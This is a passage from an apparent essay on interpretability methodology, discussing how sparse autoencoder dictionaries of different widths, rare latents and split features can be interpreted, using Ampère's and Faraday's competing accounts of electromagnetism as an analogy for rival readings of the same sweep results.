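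That would supply the rule needed to compare autoencoders of different widths. It would also turn feature splitting from a problem into a prediction to check. So far this is mostly a research plan. It depends on fine detail having limited influence at coarse scales in the network, and rare features that matter a great deal on a few inputs could be exceptions.

For now, the safest course seems to be using dictionaries to suggest candidates and other methods to test them. Consistency between dictionaries matters most when a claim is about individual latents. It matters much less for the claim that a model uses a certain plane to represent weekdays, even if someone found the plane through latents.

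### Where exploration gives no verdict

Exploration can only show the influence of conditions that somebody varies. Hachette and Desormes could have tried batteries of every size without success, because all would have been unconnected. Similarly, all the dictionaries in the procedure's grid rebuild activations by adding up fixed directions. If a network stores something in a way that no such sum describes well, every setting may miss it, and the results may still agree.

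Rare latents are another problem. If a latent appears with one seed and fires on ten tokens in a million, the researcher has few examples to examine and little reason to expect it in another run. It may be an accident of training, or it may be a real feature that is usually left out because other features fill the dictionary's limited space. Further runs would show how often it returns, but a low rate would be consistent with either explanation.

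Careful exploration can also lead to more than one set of concepts. Michael Faraday took up Ørsted's effect a year after Ampère and varied the positions of wires and needles even more thoroughly. He came to treat a magnetic pole circling a wire as the simplest case, and explained the apparent attractions and repulsions as combinations of such rotations. Ampère built his theory on forces acting at a distance between small pieces of current. Steinle describes the two schemes as incompatible, although both grew out of the same discovery and each side knew at least part of the other's work. Physicists were still arguing over later versions of them in the second half of the nineteenth century.

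Something similar could happen with split latents. One researcher might describe a group of them as a single graded quantity and another as many similar features, and both could state every rule the sweeps had revealed. Training more dictionaries of the same kind would be unlikely to settle the disagreement. The researchers would have to find an experiment whose outcome they predict differently, as Gupta and colleagues did when they moved a model's activations halfway between two weekdays.
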